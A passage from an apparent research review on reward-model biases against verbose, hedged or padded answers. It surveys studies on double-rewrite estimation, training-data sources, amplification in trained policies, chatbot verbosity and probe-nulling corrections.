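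The split helps distinguish answers that a word count would treat alike. "It is Rome" and "Rome since 1871" both have three words, but the first adds no information to "Rome", while the second adds a date. If a reward model scores both lower than "Rome" by the same amount, the cause could be length. If only "It is Rome" scores lower, the cause is more likely that the added words give no information.

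Rewriting a mathematics solution at nearly three times the length probably adds some information, such as the reason for a step, but lowers the amount per word. Fein and colleagues describe the newer models' errors as a preference for information density over correctness. This interpretation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't measure information separately from length. A test that did so would compare repetitive solutions with equally long ones that explain more.

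### Rewriting a response twice

Researchers often create minimal pairs by having a language model rewrite a response. The model may also correct spelling, change the tone or tidy the layout, and the difference in score then includes the effects of these changes. To address this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrite the response a second time to reverse the intended change, then compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

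Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short original scores 3. Any rewrite improves its style, which adds 1 point, and greater length subtracts 0.5.

| Version | Style improved | Long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | 3.0 |
| Lengthened rewrite | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Lengthened rewrite, shortened again | yes | no | 4.0 |

Added length lowers the score by 0.5 points, measured by comparing the two rewrites, which both have the improved style. Comparing the lengthened version with the original would wrongly suggest a gain of 0.5 points, because the original lacks that style.

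Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with one. One review with mistakes in 30% of its words scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6.

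A single rewrite would therefore put the vowel's effect at −2 points, while the double rewrite puts it at 0. Across the collection, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more spelling mistakes, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to 0.

The researchers ran a similar test for length, replacing the reward model with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Its output should depend on sentiment, not length. They selected sets of reviews in which the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. A simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near 0.

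Reber and colleagues applied the double-rewrite method to several leading reward models of the time. Their estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simply comparing long and short responses in a dataset, and they suggest that reports of length bias may be mainly a product of such comparisons. The developers of one model had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By the double-rewrite estimate, the developers reduced the effect of length less than the simple comparison suggested, and they may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

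The method requires that the rewriter's unintended changes not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply add to that of the intended change. Correcting spelling plausibly meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it in both directions. Length is more difficult because a rewriter may add examples when it lengthens a response and drop a necessary step when it shortens one. These changes differ with the direction, so they don't cancel.

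Fein and colleagues compared verbose GSM8K solutions, produced by a single rewrite, with the original solutions, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the rewriter's style or mistakes it introduced. Having the same language model shorten the 477-word solutions back to about 171 words, and checking that the answers were still correct, would show how much of the drop remains. Using three different rewriters, as Wang and colleagues did, protects against the habits of one model but not against those all three share.

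The size of the effect may also depend on the original response. Reber and colleagues find that the effect of adding a property to responses that lack it can differ substantially from the property's effect on responses that already have it. For example, padding a direct answer might lower its score a lot, while trimming a long answer raises its score only slightly. An average over both kinds of response would then poorly predict how the score changes when someone adds words to "Rome".

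### How large is a difference between correct answers?

A reward model that ranks "Rome" above "It is Rome" may still give them almost equal scores. RewardBench 2 includes a test called Ties, which checks whether equally correct answers receive similar scores. Each prompt has several correct answers, such as "red" and "blue" for a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the differences among the correct answers' scores must be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones.

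The same idea could show the relative size of a penalty for extra words. In this invented example, two reward models score the direct answer highest.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It is Rome | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| The capital of Italy is Rome | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Milan | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Largest difference between correct answers | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the lowest correct answer and Milan | 4.5 | 0.5 |

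In Model A, wording affects the score much less than correctness does. In Model B, the lowest correct answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong one, and a few more words might put it below. The ratio of the two differences can also be compared across reward models that use different scales, since multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would leave it unchanged.

The correct answers in the Ties test are different facts, such as different colours, rather than short and long versions of the same fact, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a reward model ignores filler. Applying the test to padded answers would also assume that "Rome" and "It is Rome" are equally good, which some readers would dispute.

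### The final answer without the working

A question about a capital city needs no reasoning, so "Rome" is a complete answer. For a mathematics problem, the working helps to show that the answer is right. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how removing the working affects the score.

The researchers used reward models trained for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect, and they output an estimated probability of correctness rather than an unbounded preference score. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much the score changed when they removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

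Leaving only the final answer consistently changed the scores most, especially on the harder problem sets, while removing the question changed them least. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models rely more on the coherence of a complete solution than on the question.

The researchers measured the absolute change in score, which ignores direction, so the result doesn't establish that bare answers score lower. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, and both score 0.5 when only the final answer remains. Both scores have moved by 0.4, but in opposite directions. In that case, the reward model has lost the information it used to distinguish right from wrong, rather than penalising short answers.

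Xu and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection with incomplete text, although not with the final answer alone. The reward model scored a shortened version of each solution, and the researchers checked whether the selected solution was correct. The table shows average accuracy on four collections of mathematics problems for two of their setups. One used a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised in mathematics, with 16 solutions per problem, and the other used a general 1-billion-parameter model, with 8 solutions per problem.

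| What the reward model saw | Specialised model, best of 16 | General model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution paired with another question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Selecting from complete solutions raised the general model's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points. Using only the first or second half of each solution kept more than 70% of that gain. The specialised model gained much less from selection, and almost all of that gain disappeared when the second half, which includes the answer, was missing. Shorter text therefore makes selection less reliable, but how much less depends on the models.

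Pairing a solution with the wrong question removed all of the general model's gain, so these reward models do use the question when it's there. If the answer is bare, the question is the only thing they can compare it with. A reward model must in effect solve the problem to judge "18", whereas it can check the steps of a written solution against each other. It needs only an association between Italy and its capital to judge "Rome", and it probably learned that when it was trained as a language model.

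This difference gives some reason to expect direct answers to score best where no reasoning is needed. The GSM8K results would fit a pattern where scores rise as a response gains the necessary working, then fall as it becomes wordy. But the evidence comes from different kinds of reward model, and no experiment here covers the full range from a bare number to a verbose solution. The mathematics reward models were also trained on correctness labels, so they may score answers with missing working differently from models trained on preferences.

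A direct test would have each reward model score the same correct and incorrect answers in three forms: the answer alone, a brief solution and a verbose one. The problems should range from factual recall to arithmetic with several steps. Each should appear once with a request for only the final answer and once with a request for the working, to show whether the scores depend on the request or are higher for short answers in both cases.

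## Where do these preferences come from?

Nobody has traced a reward model's preference for "Rome" over "It is Rome" to a cause. Researchers have had more success with related preferences, such as preferences for long responses or particular words. Their work suggests four possible causes: the preference data, efforts to remove a bias towards long responses, the language model underlying the reward model, and sound judgement about what a simple question needs.

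Some of the evidence for these causes is correlational, meaning that the preference and the supposed cause occur together. Other evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the supposed cause and check whether the preference changes too. Some of the causes are conjectures that nobody has tested.

| Possible cause | Strongest evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | New training pairs weakened a preference for long responses | intervention on chat answers, not one-word facts |
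| Curation against verbosity | Newer reward models lose accuracy on verbose solutions | conjecture |
| The pretrained model | Different starting models led to different favourite words | intervention on words about values |
| Sound judgement | No direct test | conjecture |

### Phrases that appear mostly in rejected responses

The older reward model that favoured thanks and concessions was trained on HH, an Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 response pairs. The model gave low scores to web links and to the phrase "I don't know". A reader commenting on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs's study of that model, counted for each the training pairs in which only one response contained the link or phrase.

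| Text | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response | Share preferred | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 42% | −0.33 |
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 17% | −1.55 |

The last column converts the counts to score gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model had no other information about these pairs, it would minimize its loss by scoring the response with a link 1.55 points below the other response, because e^(−1.55) equals 199/940.

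When Riggs removed a feature for "I don't know" from the model's hidden state, the score of one response rose from 4.79 to 6.02. He was looking at the responses that the removal affected most, so a rise of 1.2 points isn't typical. The rise shows that the phrase lowered the score, but not that the 230 rejected responses were the reason.

The connection to the data is therefore only a correlation. Labellers may have rejected a response because it was unhelpful or included an invented link, rather than for its wording, and nobody has edited these pairs and retrained the model to check. Only 395 pairs, about 0.25% of the dataset, differ in whether they contain "I don't know". That phrase also replaces an answer instead of introducing one, so the same counts for "I think" and "It is" would be more relevant to prefixes. Those counts would be easy to produce.

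### Do people like the longer version too?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's, then looked in the training data for the source of the models' preferences. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

For length, GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The model then wrote a longer and a shorter version of each answer using Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method.

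Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Their instructions were to pay attention to content and formatting and to justify their choice, but included no rule about padding. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. The researchers defined skew as the share of pairs in which the version with the added feature won, and miscalibration as the share in which a reward model disagreed with the majority of people.

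The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The human figure matches 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers dropped ties and split votes, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that people also disagreed often, with only 14 of the 89 decisions unanimous. The difference between the models and people is still too large to be explained by sampling error or this disagreement.

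A reward model's strong preference isn't always a mistake. The models chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists nearly as much, so miscalibration was lowest for that feature. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its response pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could lower its loss by learning either pattern as a shortcut.

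Length doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its correlation with the labels in the training sample was about the same as its correlation with people's choices between the rewrites, and people mostly chose the shorter rewrite. The sample therefore gives little sign that the labels rewarded length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. These correlations support the suggestion but don't establish the cause.

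### Retraining on rewritten pairs

The same researchers then changed the training data. They selected pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred response unchanged. For length, they counted the longer response as having the feature. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs.

The table shows the results of training on 500 new pairs for each of three features together.

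| Feature | Skew before | Skew after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated |

Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. The intervention shows that a small number of preference pairs can change how much a reward model favours length, but not that the original pairs caused the preference, because new data could also weaken a preference that came from the underlying language model.

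The effect on length is also uncertain. In a separate run with 1,000 pairs for length alone, the skew fell by 15.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 29.7. Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points, and its interval includes zero.

Judging roughly from these two numbers, the reward models seem to have moved towards short responses in general, without learning which extra words people found useful. Out of 100 choices, about 15 changed, and a net improvement of 3.4 means that about 9 changes brought the model into line with people while 6 did the opposite. People preferred the shorter version in 66% of pairs, so if every change went from the longer version to the shorter one, changing 15 choices at random would give a similar split of about 10 and 5.

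The design of the new pairs may explain this, because the longer response was always a padded version of one that had already lost. A reward model could therefore learn that longer responses lose. A better set would include pairs in which the longer response wins because its extra words answer part of the question.

### One-word winners that models had to memorise

Evidence from two other datasets suggests that a preference for very short answers is unlikely to come from ordinary human preferences. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which pairs a reward model gets right only after training on them. They used PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs), in which people compared chat models' responses during their own conversations.

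They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the correct label in the runs that included the pair, minus the average in the runs that didn't. If a pair gets 0.9 with training and 0.3 without, the difference is 0.6, so the model learned that pair individually instead of applying a general rule.

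In PRISM, the pairs that the models memorised most tended to have a brief preferred response, sometimes a single word. When the preferred response was longer or more complex than the other, the models usually ranked the pair correctly without training on it. They had learned a general rule that longer responses are better, and had to memorise the exceptions.

The researchers tested 84 features, including 23 dialogue acts (functions such as thanking or asking). The patterns they highlight mostly concern other features: length, compliance with the request, and which language model wrote the response. The features closest to the openings discussed earlier are disclaimers and the assistant's comments about its own response. In PRISM, both were associated with more memorisation, as were refusals.

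Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes. A reward model with this rule would be more likely to favour a sentence than a single word when scoring answers to a new question about a capital city. A preference for the one-word answer "Rome" would then have to come from different preference data, a different language model, or an exception the reward model had learned for simple questions.

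### What the Skywork datasets contain

The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. Its size suggests that it is also the public dataset of about 80,000 pairs that Nikulkov used. If so, it is the most likely source of the preference for "Rome". *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the contents of the dataset's first version.

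| Part | Pairs | Who or what chose the better response | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model | the best and worst of five answers |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 | a sound answer and an attractive wrong one |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | people | a more helpful and a less helpful answer |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | people | a refusal and a compliant answer |

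For version 0.2, the developers removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark.

People chose the better response in only 17% of the original pairs, while an earlier reward model chose it in 73%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in their training sample as human, but most of them probably came from ArmoRM. The advantage for lists may therefore be a preference that one reward model learned from an earlier one.

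One-word answers must be rare in this dataset. The average response has 527 tokens, about half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, and only 13% are requests for information. The model is therefore more likely to have generalized a preference between "Rome" and "It is Rome" from a pattern in much longer responses than to have learned it from similar pairs.

HelpSteer2's labellers rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, correctness and two other qualities. Liu and colleagues used only the helpfulness rating to decide which response was better, so padding counted against a response only if it lowered that rating.

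In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from version 0.2 and gathered a much larger successor dataset of 40 million pairs, 26 million of which they used for training. The two Qwen-based Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested belong to this second generation.

In the first stage, a language model wrote a short guideline for each pair, describing what a good response to that prompt needs. People then checked a portion of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. The labelling protocol also has guidance for each type of task but no single rule on padding, so a labeller could count extra detail in favour of a response to one question and against a response to another. Other language models labelled the pairs used for training in this stage, using the human decisions as examples.

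The second stage involved no people. It kept many existing labels without further checks when the best reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with them. This could strengthen any preference that model already had. If it slightly favoured short answers, labels that also favoured them would pass more easily, and the next model would learn from those labels. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

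### Did the correction go too far?

OffsetBias is the part of the Skywork data that its creators designed to oppose length bias. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, first looked for features that led language model judges to choose wrong answers. They found six, including length, concrete details such as numbers and citations, and familiar facts that don't fit the question. They then produced pairs in which the wrong answer was the more attractive one, using two methods:

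- For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a question similar to the original and answered that one instead. The good response was a plainer answer to the original question, from a weaker model or an existing dataset.
- For 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact, an irrelevant addition or a missing part.

The researchers discarded the pairs that two existing models both judged correctly. They also checked whether the wrong answers were really wrong. These two steps removed about 60% of the pairs.

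None of these pairs compares "Rome" with "It is Rome", because the losing response always contains a real error. The closest pairs are those with an irrelevant addition, which resemble an answer followed by an unrequested remark. A reward model could learn from such pairs to check for errors, but it could also learn that the more elaborate response usually loses.

Park and colleagues trained one judge with their pairs and one without, and the judge trained with the pairs did better on their test of the six features. This comparison is an intervention, but the test can't detect overcorrection. The unwanted feature is in the wrong answer in all 80 cases, so a judge that rejected every long response would do very well on the cases about length. A complete test would also need long correct answers paired with short wrong ones.

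Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' lower accuracy on verbose solutions to developers overcorrecting for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides the strongest evidence against this, at least for version 0.2. All four reward models in that study had trained on OffsetBias as part of the Skywork data, yet they favoured longer rewrites far more often than people did. Overcorrection should have made them favour longer rewrites less often.

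The second-generation models trained on far more data, so they may behave differently. But AllenAI's model had the largest drop on verbose solutions, so Skywork's curation alone can't fully explain the pattern. The type of question may also matter, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used general chat questions and Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems. If rambling solutions are rejected more often in the many mathematics pairs, a reward model could learn to favour short solutions in mathematics and long answers elsewhere, without any deliberate correction.

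The retraining experiment provides weak evidence that overcorrection is possible. After training on pairs against list formatting, miscalibration on that feature rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. For excessive agreement with the user, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both rises are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection because the models had not favoured these features more than people did before retraining.

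Overcorrection remains a conjecture until someone tests it directly. A direct test would train two reward models from the same language model, one on all of version 0.2 and the other on the same data with the OffsetBias pairs replaced by ordinary ones. If only the first scored "Rome" well above "It is Rome", the OffsetBias pairs would be the cause. The comparisons in *Skywork-Reward* don't isolate the effect of these pairs. A Llama-based model scored 67.3 on RewardBench's hardest chat questions after training on a general dataset of 700,000 pairs, and 84.5 after training on the unfiltered Skywork collection, but the two datasets differ in almost every way.

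### Preferences from before the preference data

A reward model is built on a language model that has already been trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. Riggs guessed that most of the features he found came from that earlier training, and that preference training mainly reuses them. He called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis.

Christian and colleagues' 2025 study of one-word replies provides some evidence. The replies covered each model's whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The researchers used regression to test whether more common English words scored higher on questions about the best, greatest and worst thing ever. Because positive words are also more common, they repeated the analysis with a control for how positive or negative each word is.

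| Question | Models that favoured common words | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| the greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| the worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The control removed most of the effect for "best" but not for "worst". So some reward models overvalue common words, but the number of models that do depends on the question. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from the language model, which learned how common each word is. They didn't test this by changing the language model, so it is a conjecture.

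The effect should also produce the opposite preference. "It" and "is" are among the most common English words, so a bonus for common words should raise the score of "It is Rome", unless the bonus works differently in phrases than in one-word replies.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting model affects a reward model's preferences, although they used words about values rather than answers to factual questions. They trained reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference pairs and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher.

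The difference was widest at the start of training. On the Skywork data, it narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more pairs reduced the difference, though it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. In a further test, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that much training.

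They also found the same difference in the language models before any preference training. To compare two models, they gave each word the score

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to the word as a reply and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The second factor is positive when Llama finds the word more likely. The first keeps very unlikely words from dominating the ranking. With invented probabilities of 0.05 for Gemma and 0.40 for Llama, a word would score 0.225 × 2.08 = 0.47. Among about 85,000 tokens, the real top score was 0.50 for "Freedom", while "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried.

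This is good evidence that reward models can inherit preferences, but none of the words tested relates to directness. To test directness with the same design, a researcher could train reward models from Qwen, Llama and Gemma on identical data and compare the score gap between "Rome" and "It is Rome" in each. If the gap differed between the three and already appeared in the probabilities that the original language models give to the two complete answers, inheritance would be the likely cause. If the gap was the same in all three and changed with the training pairs, the likely cause would be the training data.

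### Has the model learned what the question needs?

A reward model could also score "Rome" highest because it has learned that a question about one fact needs only that fact in the answer. The other causes could still apply, since the model must have learned this from some data. The OffsetBias pairs that contain wrong facts and irrelevant additions would be a natural source.

A simple calculation supports this kind of judgement. Suppose an additional true fact adds v points of value for the reader and a false one subtracts c points. If the fact has probability q of being true, adding it helps on average only when q × v is greater than (1 − q) × c. When nobody asked for the fact, v is small. With v = 0.1 and c = 3, the fact must be at least 97% likely to be true to be worth adding.

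This reasoning applies to suffixes that add a claim, such as "also known as The Eternal City". It doesn't justify a lower score for "It is", except for the moment it takes to read. There is also some evidence against the reasoning, because one Skywork model gave higher average scores to responses with invented details, as described earlier. A model with a sound rule about risky claims shouldn't do that.

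The earlier two-part question about a capital and its river wouldn't detect a model that gives credit for requested facts but deducts for every extra word. A better test would add a true fact to "Rome", using the same number of words each time, and vary how hard that fact is to check. To measure difficulty, a researcher could record how often the reward model scores a false version of a similar fact above the true one. The table uses the invented values of v and c from above and a fixed penalty of 0.5 for the habit.

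| Words added to "Rome" | Model's error rate on such facts | Change in score from a habit | Change in score from judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | no claim | −0.50 | 0 |
| An easy fact | 1% | −0.50 | +0.07 |
| A hard fact | 30% | −0.50 | −0.83 |

A reward model that favours short answers would lower the scores of all three longer answers by the same amount, while one that penalises the risk of error would mainly lower the score of the answer with the hard fact. If a model did both, the drop for filler would measure how much of its preference for "Rome" is unrelated to the risk of error.

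## What do these preferences do to trained models, and can they be corrected?

A small difference in score can have a large effect on a policy, because training keeps shifting the policy towards the responses that score higher. Researchers can remove much of a reward model's penalty for verbose or hedged answers without retraining it. The corrected reward models do better on tests built around such answers, but there is little evidence so far that they lead to better policies.

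### From a small gap to a fixed habit

For a given drift penalty β, the best possible policy follows a known formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use to study biased rewards. Each response's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β).

If one response scores d points more than another, the odds of giving it rather than the other grow by a factor of e^(d/β). Suppose a starting policy answers "Rome" 20% of the time and "It is Rome" 80% of the time, and "Rome" scores 0.2 points more.

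| β | Factor for the odds of "Rome" | New share of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

Only about 55% of labellers would choose "Rome" at this gap, but with a small β the policy would give that answer almost every time. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a short run stops well before it.

Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still produce different policies. Best-of-N selection also magnifies small score gaps. In a sample of eight responses from the same starting policy, "Rome" appears at least once 83% of the time, and it is selected whenever it appears.

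### A policy trained with a reward model that penalises hedging

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised both hedged and verbose answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues. They trained the policy for 600 steps with β at 0.02 and repeated the run with four random seeds.

The reward model's preference for unhedged answers didn't make the policy more confident. After training, the policy's responses averaged 204 tokens and its stated confidence averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly answered 56% of the factual questions in the TriviaQA dataset. Both confidence and accuracy were about the same as before training.

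This is weak evidence that the preference is harmless in general. The starting policy may have hedged so rarely that there was little to remove, or 600 steps may have been too few. Average stated confidence is also an indirect measure, because a policy could drop phrases such as "I think" and still report a confidence of 0.80 when asked. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training, and none measured the trained policy's stated confidence, so other experiments don't help much.

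### How much do chatbots add to a short answer?

Chatbots on the market often say far more than a simple question needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a short reply. It has 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 unclear inputs such as "help". For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, then counted how many more characters a chatbot used.

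If the shortest reply is "Rome", "It is Rome" has an excess of 6 characters and "The capital of Italy is Rome." has an excess of 25. The researchers tested 76 models without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and calculated each model's median excess. These are some of the results for factual questions.

| Model | Median excess (characters) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 28 |
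| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 303 |
| Qwen-Plus with reasoning | 1,125.5 |

Half of the 76 models had a median excess above 127 characters, or roughly 20 words. Twenty models had a median of about 50 or below, which is enough to restate the question but little more. For example, "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter". Longer replies usually added facts. When asked for the largest planet, DeepSeek V3.2 also described Jupiter's diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot.

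Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the newest chatbots. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were correct, and they counted a full sentence as excess even though some readers prefer one.

YapBench doesn't show which reward model, if any, caused the excess. A chatbot can also learn to add facts before any reinforcement learning, from the example conversations that developers train it on. A general preference for length wouldn't explain GPT-5's results well, because it had the lowest excess on factual questions but a median of 272.5 characters on unclear inputs. To test the cause, researchers could train two copies of the same language model, one with a reward model that scores "Rome" highest and the other with a reward model that scores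 a full sentence highest, and run YapBench on both.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues' correction, probe nulling, changes the hidden state just before the scoring layer turns it into a number. For verbosity, it works as follows:

1. The reward model reads many correct answers in a verbose and a concise version, and the researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each.
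2. They average the hidden states of the verbose answers, average those of the concise answers, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. They rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, which represents the typical difference between the two sets.
4. For each new response with hidden state h, they calculate p·h, which measures how far h extends along that direction.
5. They replace h with h − α(p·h)p and let the scoring layer calculate the score as usual. At α = 1, nothing remains along p.

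In an invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. The score is the first number minus half the second, and p is (0, 1).

| Response | Hidden state | Score before | Corrected state | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 1.5 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Verbose, correct | (2, 4) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Concise, wrong | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 |

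Before the correction, the verbose correct answer scores below the wrong one. Afterwards, both correct answers score 2 and the wrong one scores 1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the difference between verbose and concise answers may include something useful, such as clearer explanation. Nulling this difference would remove credit for that too.

The table shows how often a correct GSM8K solution beat an incorrect one before and after nulling.

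| Reward model | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after | Concise correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 19.3 percentage points on verbose answers and did not fall on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points, too little to rule out chance. DeBERTa stopped preferring long answers, but it also no longer showed any sign of distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. One language model wrote the verbose solutions for both the probe and the test from the same prompt, so part of the improvement may depend on how that model pads its answers.

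### Corrected scores for hedges and confidence labels

For hedges, the researchers built p from hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Nulling p almost eliminated the hedging penalty, which had averaged 22.6 percentage points. The remaining penalties ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points, where a negative value means the hedge helped. For Skywork-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, the share of hedged correct answers that outscored a direct wrong answer rose from 66.8% to 81.1%.

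The corrected reward models also treated hedges more sensibly. On questions a model had ranked correctly, it still scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one more than half the time, in all 20 combinations of model and collection. On questions it had ranked incorrectly, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20. This is probably because nulling removes only the average effect of a hedge. The remaining effect varies by question and seems to include some information about how doubtful the answer is.

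Confidence labels were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues removed one direction for each of the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and varied the strength of the removal, α. At α = 1, the correlation between the preferred label and the model's success on the question rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the two Llama models, the directions apparently contained useful information as well as a general preference for one label.

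Halving the strength avoided the damage. AllenAI-Llama-8B then rose to 0.33, while Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength (α) separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers, and check the chosen value on new questions.

### Does the correction improve the choice of answers?

Correcting one fault could damage the rest of the reward model. Nulling the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points, while the two larger Skywork models hardly changed. The researchers' statistical test ruled out an average loss of more than 5 points. That margin is generous, because the leaderboard's top five models differ by only about 5 points.

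They also tried best-of-64 selection. For general instructions from AlpacaEval, they built new probes from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. The average absolute within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

DeBERTa accounts for that entire rise, improving from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models changed by no more than 0.2 points, because their scores had almost no correlation with length among the 64 attempts even before correction. On AlpacaEval, a judge whose verdicts were adjusted for length slightly favoured the selections of four corrected models. But AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had gained the most on verbose mathematics solutions, chose worse answers to general instructions after correction, and the judge preferred its selections only 46.2% of the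 time.

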